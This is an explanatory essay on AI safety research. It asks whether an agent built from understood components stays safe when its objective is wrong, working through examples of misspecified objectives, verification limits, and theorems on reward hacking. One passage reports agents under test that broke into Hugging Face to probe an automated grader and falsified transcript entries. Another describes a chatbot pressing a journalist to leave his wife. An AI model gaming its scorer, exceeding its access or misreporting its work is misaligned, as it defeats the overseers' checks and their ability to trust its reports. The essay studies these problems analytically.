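# Whether an AI Agent Built from Understood Components Is Safe When Its Objective Is Wrong

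## Agents built from understood components, and what an objective is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and much of the field's work goes into the machinery that connects perception to action. Some researchers want to build that machinery from parts whose meaning they know in advance, so that an engineer can work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts, as engineers do for aircraft. The best known of them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's most widely used textbook. Such an agent still needs an objective, and the people who write it can get it wrong or leave something out. If they do, is the agent safe because its designers understand every part of it? If it is only partly safe, how much of that safety comes from their understanding?

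### The parts of the agent

In *Safe AI*, a set of slides from May 2023, Russell draws three diagrams, each with sensory input going in and behaviour coming out. The first has only a question mark in between. The second, for deep learning, has a single trained network. The third, which he labels knowledge-based, has several components. Perception estimates the current state, a store of knowledge supports reasoning about it, and deliberation over possible futures produces plans. A reactive response covers behaviour that needs no deliberation.

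An imaginary controller decides each morning whether to water a field. Its perception comes from a moisture probe in the soil, and its state estimate is the probability that the soil is dry. Its world model describes how the crop fares if the controller waters or waits, and its planner uses that model to compare the two actions. Its objective assigns a number to each way the season can turn out. No label on Russell's diagram names an objective, but deliberation requires one, because a program that compares futures needs some measure of which is better.

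An agent built from understood components can contain learned parts. Russell's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves in the traditional way, but deep neural networks choose which branches to explore and evaluate the positions at the end of them. An engineer can state what each network is for without being able to explain how it reaches its answer. Russell proposes the stricter requirement that parts have a known semantics, meaning a precise statement of what each part represents or computes.

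### What a known semantics is

A probabilistic program, written in a language built for describing uncertain situations, shows what such a statement looks like. Here is the controller's state estimate:

```
Dry    ~ Bernoulli(0.3)
Sensor ~ if Dry then Bernoulli(0.9) else Bernoulli(0.2)

evidence:  Sensor = 1
query:     P(Dry = 1)
```

The tilde means "has the distribution", and Bernoulli(0.3) is a variable that takes the value 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. So the soil is dry on 30% of mornings, and the probe reads 1 on 90% of dry mornings and 20% of wet ones.

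*Unifying Logic and Probability* (Russell, 2015) explains how to read such a text. It can be run as a small simulation of mornings, but its meaning is a probability distribution over everything that could happen in a run. The soil could be dry with a probe reading of 1 (probability 0.27), dry with a reading of 0 (0.03), wet with a reading of 1 (0.14), or wet with a reading of 0 (0.56). The evidence line rules out the two cases with a reading of 0. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.41, of which dry soil accounts for 0.27, so the answer to the query is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. That answer is correct whatever algorithm the engineer uses to compute it, and an algorithm that returned 0.5 would have a demonstrable bug.

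Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a probabilistic program, NET-VISA, that helps monitor the treaty banning nuclear tests. Its first version took a few minutes to write, and in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of random variables. NET-VISA missed 11.1% of seismic events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, while the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4%. This is good evidence for one component, but NET-VISA only infers what happened underground from sensor readings. It has no planner and no objective, so its results don't show how well the method would work for whole agents. Russell also conceded in the 2015 article that general-purpose inference for probabilistic programming languages was still too slow, and that most real applications needed specially built algorithms.

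### Russell's definition of well-founded AI

Russell calls the programme well-founded AI. In his Senate testimony he defined it as systems that build on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as a logical or probabilistic knowledge system, and that allow "the derivation of overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures". The May 2023 slides add that the agent must run on verified software and operate in a secure digital ecosystem.

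He explained the term more plainly in *Community Perspective*, a 2023 interview for AI2050, the fellowship programme that funds the work. "Well-founded", he said, means that people can understand rigorously how the system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". In the watering controller, "what it knows" is the probabilistic program and the world model, "what it wants" is the table of numbers for outcomes, and "what it will do" follows from putting them together. According to AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, the project combines probabilistic programming languages with a theory of component-based agent design and with formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

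The definition doesn't cover whether the objective is a good one. Russell treats that as a separate line of research. His testimony lists "at least four important threads" on AI that is safe by design. They are well-founded AI, learning human preferences, formal oracles, which may take only provably sound steps of reasoning, and formal methods for software in general. Learning human preferences includes both the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots and assistance games, in which a machine works for a human payoff it does not know. His slides also present "Provably Beneficial AI" and "Well-founded AI" separately. A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called well-founded AI "complementary" to assistance games.

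Russell wants assistance games and semantically rigorous representations in the same machine. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an Oxford lecture of February 2025 in which he argued for both under the heading of provably beneficial AI. But a system can easily have one without the other. Developers apply human feedback to networks nobody can read, and a chess program with a fully legible search has learned nothing about anyone's preferences.

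In the AI2050 interview, Russell claims that success would leave humanity with "absolute confidence" that AI systems will go on acting in its best interests. The definition alone cannot support that claim. If an engineer derives an agent's behaviour from its parts, and the objective is one of those parts, the derivation shows how well the agent will serve that objective. Concluding that the agent will act in anyone's best interests requires a further premise about the objective, which the work on preferences would have to supply.

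### Choosing by expected utility

The mathematics of the planner is short. A state is a description of how things stand at some moment, in as much detail as the model distinguishes: here, dry soil or wet. An action is something the agent can do. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ follows if the agent takes action a in state s. A utility function U assigns each resulting state a number, higher for better. Since the agent is seldom sure which state it is in, it also carries the estimate b(s), the probability it gives to being in state s. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible results, weighted by how probable each one is:

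EU(a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

An expected-utility planner computes this for every available action and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the controller assigns a utility of 100 to a healthy crop and 0 to a failed one. Watering produces a healthy crop with probability 0.9 if the soil is dry and 0.6 if it is wet. Waiting does so with probability 0.3 if the soil is dry and 0.9 if it is wet. When the probe reads 1, the probability that the soil is dry is 0.66, so watering has an expected utility of about 80 and waiting about 50. When the probe reads 0, the probability of dry soil drops to 0.05, and waiting has the higher expected utility, at about 87 compared with 62 for watering.

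A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation. The controller's policy is to water on a reading of 1 and wait on a reading of 0. More generally, it waters exactly when the probability it assigns to dry soil is above one third. This is an "overall agent property" under Russell's definition, and we can derive it from the parts with a little algebra, without running the controller.

Most agents act many times. Designers then usually attach a reward to each step and have the agent look for the policy with the highest expected value of

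R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward now, R₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The idea underneath is old. Russell (2022) traces the advice to maximise expected value to the theologian Antoine Arnauld in 1662, and the modern justification to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

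### Written and true objectives

The U in the formula is whatever the designers entered. Call it the written objective. The true objective is what the people affected want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Suppose that the controller draws its water from a village well, that watering always lowers the level, and that the villagers would count this as a loss of 40 on the same scale. On a morning when the probe reads 1, the planner's choice depends on what the designers entered for the well:

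| Loss counted for lowering the well | Value of watering | Value of waiting | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the designers left the well out) | 80 | 50 | water |
| 10 (they included it, at too small a weight) | 70 | 50 | water |
| 40 (what the villagers want) | 40 | 50 | wait |

A written objective is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective. It is incomplete if it does so because it leaves out something people care about. The objective in the first row is incomplete, while the one in the second row mentions everything that matters but is still misspecified.

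In the second row, "outcomes" has to include gambles over results. Whether the loss is 10 or 40, the four possible results rank in the same order: a healthy crop with a full well is best, then a healthy crop with a lowered well, then a failed crop with a full well, and last a failed crop with a lowered well. The two objectives still disagree about what to do, because the choice in the morning is between gambles over those results, and the size of the gaps in utility determines which gamble is better. Russell (2022) includes gambles by describing human objectives as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". Different numbers alone don't make objectives disagree, though, since multiplying every utility by ten changes no choice.

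The true objective is harder to work with than the written one because a designer cannot inspect it. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, that a request is "evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". There may not even be a single function to find. The villagers may disagree about the well, and they may care about it more in ten years than they do now. Russell (2022) lists combining many people's preferences and coping with changing preferences among the open problems. Treating the true objective as one fixed U is therefore a simplification. It is good enough to show that a written objective is wrong, as in the first two rows, but much less help in specifying the right one.

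### The standard model and King Midas

The watering controller follows a pattern that Russell calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and build a machine that optimises it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives two examples from AI. A problem-solving program receives a goal and a cost function and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function and a discount factor and learns a policy by trial and error. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics work in much the same way.

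The pattern concerns how the objective gets into the machine, and it applies to both legible planners and opaque networks. Its distinguishing assumption is that the objective is fixed and known. Russell finds this historically odd, because AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions, yet mostly went on treating the objective as certain. The controller's program likewise assigns a probability to the soil being dry but not to whether the well matters.

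Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and found that his food turned to gold too. In the testimony, Russell uses "the King Midas problem" for AI systems that pursue fixed, misspecified objectives, and calls it the most obvious failure of the standard model. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes it as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the terms above, Midas's wish was an incomplete written objective, even though he understood every word of it.

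Russell's present-day example is social media recommender systems, which maximise clicks or engagement. He argues that they learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. The evidence for this is limited to theoretical analysis and simulations in his testimony, and he says that outsiders cannot run the large experiments that would test the idea because the companies will not cooperate.

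The comparison also leaves out a condition in the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 version of the warning. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, which sets out Russell's case for general readers, quotes Wiener's warning that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine if it is one "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". Wiener thought a badly chosen purpose was a minor risk as long as machines were stupid, because people could reset the machine and try again. The villagers can do the same, since they will notice the well dropping and switch off the watering controller.

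## What understanding the components guarantees and what it leaves open

Switching off the watering controller limits the damage once the well has started to drop. Engineers who understand the controller's parts hope to do better by proving, before anyone turns it on, how it will behave.

Such a proof could address either of two questions that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes: verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) keeps the distinction, and its glossary defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". For an agent, the written objective is a large part of the specification, and the needs of those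 people are the true objective.

### The argument step by step

Understanding the components helps engineers to verify an agent, but it does not validate the agent's objective:

1. The engineers know what each component computes and how the components connect.
2. From this they can prove that the agent follows the policy with the highest expected score on its written objective, according to its own world model.
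3. The proof takes the written objective as an input, and would go through just as well with a different objective in its place.
4. So the proof gives no information about whether the written objective agrees with the true one.
5. Where the two disagree, the policy that scores best on the written objective can be a bad one for the people affected.
6. Therefore a proof about the components does not, by itself, show that the agent is safe for those people.

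Steps 1 and 2 generously assume that well-founded AI succeeds completely. Russell and colleagues hope for a "componentized architecture", in which engineers combine guarantees about individual parts into properties of the whole, but they also explain why this is hard. Designers know a robot's environment only partially, unlike the machine on which ordinary software runs, which they know exactly. Statistical guarantees for learned parts hold mostly in simplified settings, and even there they require impractically large samples. For agents with several overlapping layers, researchers lack the formal tools even to compare designs. The argument would still hold if researchers overcame all these difficulties.

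For simple planners, researchers have already done what step 2 describes. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains computer-checked proofs that two standard planning algorithms work as intended. One of them, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. In finite time, it produces a policy as close to optimal as required. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) provides a verified program for a related algorithm, and the program ran fast enough in experiments to be practical.

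These proofs also bear out step 3. The 2021 theorem covers every finite problem with a discount factor in which someone has supplied the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It holds whatever the rewards are, which makes it useful to engineers but also means that it can't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones.

Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem as a conditional, in which behaviour satisfies requirements ψ if the environment satisfies assumptions φ. For a planner, φ is roughly that the world model is accurate, and ψ is that the agent maximises its written objective. A verified agent can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the designers should have asked for a clean floor. Because the robot can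 empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again.

Russell and colleagues say that engineers can't verify the specification itself, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. If somebody wrote one, it would be another written objective, and the engineers would have to ask whether that one was right.

### The tidying robot

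Suppose a robot has to put a piece of rubbish in the bin. Its designers give it 10 points for doing so and take off 1 point for every step. On the direct route, the robot takes 4 steps but knocks over a vase. The detour takes 6 steps and avoids the vase. The designers left the vase out of the scoring, but the people who live in the house value it at 20 points on the same scale.

On the written objective, the direct route scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the detour scores 10 − 6 = 4, so a planner proven optimal takes the direct route and breaks the vase. Discounting doesn't change this, since the direct route takes fewer steps and earns its 10 points sooner. For the household, the direct route is worth 6 − 20 = −14 and the detour is worth 4. A robot that stayed in its cupboard would be worth 0, so the household would prefer even that to the direct route.

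Nothing in the robot has malfunctioned. Its map is accurate, its arithmetic is right, and an engineer can follow each step of the calculation.

The omission matters only because the household values the vase at more than 2 points, the difference between the two routes' written scores. If they valued it at 1 point, the direct route would be worth 5 to them and the detour 4, so the robot would do what they wanted even though its objective was incomplete. This is why the wording in step 5 is that the policy "can be" a bad one. A misspecified objective does harm when the planner finds a policy on which the objective and people's values differ enough to matter. One theorem about incomplete objectives gives conditions under which continued optimisation eventually makes people worse off.

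A reasonable objection is that engineers who understand the parts can do more than prove that the planner is optimal. They could also prove that the robot never enters the square where the vase stands, or make that a rule the planner has to obey. The robot would then take the detour, and the household would get its 4 points.

The argument doesn't rule out adding a rule about the vase, and being able to do so is a real advantage of a design that people can analyse. But the engineers have to know that the vase matters before they can write the rule, and with that knowledge they could equally well have included the vase in the objective, with any penalty above 2 points. The robot's map also has to include the vase, because a planner that models only walls, rubbish and a bin can't apply a rule about anything else.

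### Splitting the loss

The household's loss has two sources, and a little algebra separates them. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, meaning its expected value on the true objective when the agent follows it in the real world. Let π\* be the policy with the highest true value, π_w the policy that would score best on the written objective in the real world, and π the policy the agent actually follows. Then

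V(π\*) − V(π) = [V(π\*) − V(π_w)] + [V(π_w) − V(π)]

V(π_w) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels, and the equation holds for any agent and any objective. The first bracket, the objective loss, is what people lose when an agent pursues the written objective perfectly. The second, the planning loss, is how the agent's failure to pursue that objective perfectly affects people.

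The objective loss is never negative, because no policy has a higher true value than π\*. It also doesn't contain π, so no improvement to the planner can change it. The planning loss can be positive or negative. An optimality proof guarantees that no policy beats π_w on the written objective, but plenty of policies may beat it on the true one. In the robot's case, the objective loss is 4 − (−14) = 18, whatever the robot does:

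| What the robot does | Written score | True value | Objective loss | Planning loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders for 4 steps, then takes the direct route | 2 | −18 | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Takes the direct route | 6 | −14 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Stays in its cupboard | 0 | 0 | 18 | −14 | 4 |
| Takes the detour | 4 | 4 | 18 | −18 | 0 |

A better planner improves the behavior of the robot that wanders by removing 4 wasted steps, which the household dislikes too. It makes the robot that takes the detour worse for the household, because the detour was a mistake under the written objective but happened to protect the vase.

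Suppose an imperfect planner takes the direct route with probability p and the detour otherwise. Its expected written score is 4 + 2p and its expected true value is 4 − 18p, so each point it gains on the written objective lowers the true value to the household by 9 points. If engineers improve the planner until p rises from 0.5 to 1, its written score rises from 5 to 6, which would look like progress to anyone tracking only that score, but its true value drops from −5 to −14.

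A wrong world model adds to the planning loss instead. Suppose the designers correct the objective so that a broken vase subtracts 20 points, but the robot's map shows the vase on a shelf when it is on the floor. The planner calculates a score of 6 for the direct route, takes it, and breaks the vase. The household again loses 18 points, but now the objective loss is 0 and the planning loss is 18. A better sensor would have prevented this accident, but it would not have helped the robot whose objective omitted the vase.

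The same algebra shows what an engineer would need in order to turn a proof of optimality into a proof of safety. Let U(π) be the expected written score of a policy in the real world, and suppose that U and V never differ by more than some amount ε, whatever the policy. Then

V(π\*) ≤ U(π\*) + ε ≤ U(π_w) + ε ≤ V(π_w) + 2ε

The middle inequality holds because π_w scores at least as well as any other policy on the written objective. So the objective loss is at most 2ε. For the robot, ε is 20 and the limit is 40, well above the actual loss of 18, but the limit would be reassuring if ε were small enough. However, ε measures the distance between the written objective and what people want, and an engineer could understand every component perfectly without knowing how large that distance is.

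### What happened to some verified software

Verified software gives some idea of how proofs like these hold up in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proven them correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with each other, and the protocols for doing so are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs.

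None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

Several of the shim bugs are clear cases of a sound proof with a false assumption. The algorithm in a system called Chapar assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make a server apply an old update again, so a user might see the reply to a request without seeing the request. The developers responded that the system guarantees consistency if the communication properties they assumed hold. In the notation above, this means φ implies ψ, which is true but of little use to anyone whose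 network doesn't satisfy φ.

In another system, IronFleet, the specification was at fault. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and users generally expect the system to carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but disputed that it was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proven and thought the application could remove duplicates itself. A proof about the code could not settle this disagreement about what the system ought to do.

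The verification tools could also fail. A bug in IronFleet's tools sometimes caused them to pass any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, so a passing result did not always mean that the program had been proved correct.

The sample is only three research prototypes, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. They also found 12 protocol bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems, but caution against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after such a long search is good evidence that verification worked on the parts it covered. The bugs in the verified systems were in the assumptions, specifications and tools.

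There is reason to expect wrong specifications to do more damage in planners than they did here. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component fails only if the developers make two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or the verifier that hides it. IronFleet's specification was incomplete, but this caused no wrong results, because a programmer had separately written the code that handles repeated requests. A planner's written objective, by contrast, is both the standard used in the proof and what determines the robot's behaviour. If the designers leave the vase out of the objective, no other code would steer the robot around it.

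The researchers suggest testing specifications, for example by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether the proof fails. They also suggest proving that a specification has the properties people expect, though they concede that this would "leave open the correctness of the top-most specification". People have to judge that specification themselves, because there is no higher one to check it against.

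### A known wrong objective and an unknown one

A proven planner with a bad objective may still be preferable to a system whose objectives are unknown. In July 2023, Russell described the King Midas problem to the Senate subcommittee and then said that the situation was worse with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because "we don't even know what their objectives are".

He reasons that these models learn to imitate human writing in training, and people usually write to achieve something, such as persuading a reader or keeping a job. A model that learns to imitate the words may therefore also pick up the goals. Because its training text comes from millions of people, it may pick up many inconsistent goals, and the conversation so far may determine which one takes effect. In December, Russell repeated in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) that one would expect human-like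 objectives from such training, "but we cannot determine what those are or when they might be activated".

Russell's example is Sydney, a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had built into its Bing search engine. In February 2023 it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. This is weak evidence that the model had a goal, because it might have just been continuing a familiar kind of romantic dialogue. Nobody could inspect an objective to find out which explanation was right, which is the difficulty Russell was describing.

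By 2026, investigators had better evidence, but they still had to infer what AI agents were trying to do. In July of that year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports what three outside researchers concluded after six days at OpenAI. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

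The researchers concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how an automated scorer graded the agents' test, rather than to steal the answers. The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's own account as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The agents had also falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only on a small scale in the cases that METR found. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, and their work did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training. The agents' written reasoning makes Russell's 2023 claim that "we have no way to find out" look too strong. But even with a great deal of computing power, the three researchers identified only a probable motive and did not establish its origin.

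If the household asks why the tidying robot broke the vase, an engineer can answer that the direct route scored 6 and the detour scored 4. The engineer can also say that any penalty above 2 points for breaking the vase would have changed the robot's choice. All of this could be known before the robot moved, so someone who inspected the design and knew about the vase could have corrected the objective in time.

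Russell's comparison concerns how much people know, and an agent with an unknown objective won't necessarily do more harm. A robot run by a language model might walk around the vase without being told to, because people who write about tidying rooms nearly always assume that the ornaments should survive. Imitation would then have given it a concern that the designers of the proven planner forgot, and its household would be better off than the planner's. Russell accepts that imitation can produce human-like goals, but he argues that a machine should pursue them only on people's behalf, since nearly everything people want for themselves, such as a spouse or wealth and power, would cause trouble if a machine wanted it for itself. People can't tell by inspecting the model whether it has acquired either kind of goal. Its owners could watch it tidy a hundred rooms without breaking anything and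 still not know whether it avoided the vases because they were valuable or because they were never on the shortest route.

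## How an incomplete objective turns harmful under strong optimisation

The tidying robot broke only one vase, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out conditions under which the harm from an incomplete objective has no limit. The agent in the paper's model may make people better off for a while. If it keeps optimising, though, it eventually leaves them worse off than before it started.

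### The theorem and its conditions

In the model, the world has L attributes, each a quantity people want more of, such as the health of a crop or the level of a well. True utility U increases whenever one attribute increases and the rest stay the same. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

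People then give a robot a proxy, which is a written objective that stands in for the true one. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value. The model does not specify how the robot does this, so the results apply to a fully legible planner as well as an opaque network.

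If the world reaches a final state as the robot optimises the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This may be harmless, because the floor may be a comfortable one. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Pick any level of utility u, however low, and call a state acceptable if it is possible and has a utility of at least u. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be compact for every u. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. It also requires the floor of at least one unmentioned attribute to be low enough. Then optimising any incomplete proxy ends with a utility of u or less.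 The proof has four steps:

1. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them, s\*, has the highest proxy score.
2. Starting from s\*, lower an unmentioned attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one. The low floor guarantees that there is room to do this.
3. The new state is possible and scores higher than s\*, so it can't be acceptable.
4. The robot is heading for the highest possible score, which is above that of s\*. Once its score passes that of s\*, every state it reaches is unacceptable.

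Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a converse. If compactness fails for some u, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or above. Other incomplete proxies may still be unsafe.

### Two attributes and ten units

Suppose people care about two attributes, x and y, that their true utility is ln x + ln y, and that x + y can be at most 10. The designers forget about y and give a robot the proxy objective ln x. Both attributes start at 2, and the robot uses up the spare resources before it takes anything from y.

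| State (x, y) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| (8, 2) | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| (9.58, 0.42) | 2.26 | 1.39 |
| (9.99, 0.01) | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Between the first two rows, the proxy and the true utility both rise by 1.39. Tests during this stretch would show that every gain on the proxy was an equal gain for people, so early success does not show that the proxy is safe. From (8, 2) onwards, the robot can increase x only by reducing y. The ninth unit of x adds 0.12 to utility, but losing a unit of y to get it subtracts 0.69. By the last row, the proxy has risen by another 0.22, while true utility has fallen by about 5.1.

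The fourth row is the s\* of the proof when u is the starting utility of 1.39. Every possible state with a larger x than this row leaves people worse off than at the start. Strictly, the example falls outside the theorem, because the theorem requires utility to be defined for every combination of numbers, and the logarithm is undefined at zero and below. The proof still works because the acceptable states for each u form a closed and bounded region.

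Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, ending in a net loss whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

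### When an omission does no lasting harm

The size of the loss depends heavily on the floor. If y could never drop below 1, the robot would finish at (9, 1) with a utility of 2.20, and people would be better off than at the start despite the omission. The recommender's loss is also limited if none of its attributes can go below zero. With the sum of revenue and engagement as its proxy, it would end with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1, well below the 20 that an even split would give.

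Omitting an attribute is also harmless if the attributes are perfect substitutes. If the true utility is x + y, moving a unit from y to x leaves utility unchanged, and the robot ends at the best possible total of 10. A robot would also have no reason to change an omitted attribute that uses none of the resources it needs. The watering controller competes with the villagers for water, but changing the colour of the pump house would not give it any more.

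Giving an attribute too little weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. If the designers had written 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, the robot would have stopped at (9, 1), because the proxy would have penalised the loss of the last unit of y. So a long list of attributes with rough weights may be safer than a short list with exact ones, at least when each attribute matters more as it runs short.

Compactness is probably the easiest condition to meet in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if, besides some technical requirements, each attribute becomes worth less relative to the resources it takes as people get more of it. That is true of much of what people want. The assumption that attributes have no lower limit is less realistic, since a well can't hold less than no water, though an empty well still does a village serious harm. Where such limits exist, the theorem's "arbitrarily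 low" is best read as "as low as the limits allow".

The theorem's assumption that the robot reaches the highest possible score also fails for simple machines. The watering controller can only water or wait, so it can't strip the village of everything its objective omits. A planner with more actions and a better world model would come closer to meeting the assumption.

### Limiting the robot's impact or updating its objective

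One remedy in the paper is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain on the proxy is then a gain in people's true utility, because the other attributes do not change. In the example, y stays at 2 and the robot stops at (8, 2), short of the maximum utility of 3.22 at (5, 5). The remedy works only if the robot can avoid affecting things nobody has told it about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard, because the list of such things is long and unknown.

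The other remedy is interaction, in which people inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between inspections the robot might wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the robot off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up one thing only to get more of another. People then choose the proxy by sensitivity, the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. If the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, raising the proxy raises true utility as long as the world stays close to where it was. At (8, 2), x has a sensitivity of 1/8 and y has a sensitivity of 1/2, so people would switch the proxy to y.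 The robot would then move through (7, 3) and (6, 4), raising utility from 2.77 to 3.04 and then 3.18, until the sensitivities became equal at (5, 5).

The guarantee depends on people seeing the whole state, knowing which attributes matter most at that moment, and acting before the robot has changed the state much. The robot must also let them change its objective. If these conditions hold and the robot can also keep the other attributes fixed between inspections, a proxy of the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state.

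### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Designers might prefer a proxy that they could optimise without watching. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what such a proxy would have to be like. A pair of objectives is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J is the expected value of a policy on each objective. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no improvement on one objective can make things worse on the other.

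Their cleaning robot example shows that some omissions are harmless. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the missing kitchen can never outweigh a room the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although those two rooms together are worth twice as much. In this example, omissions are safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than the least important thing included.

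If the set of policies includes ones that act at random, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the weights set by the objective. Each objective is therefore a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in behaviour raises the value under one objective and lowers it under the other, and random policies make such changes possible everywhere. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same restriction holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

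For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite problem, every true objective has an unhackable proxy that isn't just a restatement of it. This is some comfort, because at least one of the best policies in such a problem is always deterministic. But the theorem only proves that a suitable proxy exists, and checking a particular one means comparing it with the true objective.

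Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing robot's objective as hackable because some policy that washes no dishes would solve climate change, though a robot is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true objective than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

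If y has a floor of 1, the two definitions give different results for the two-attribute world. The proxy ln x ranks (9, 1) above (8, 2), so Skalse's group would call it hackable. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, optimising it would not count as hacking if the base policy leaves the world at (2, 2), because the robot's outcome is still better than that.

### Why the true value rises and then falls

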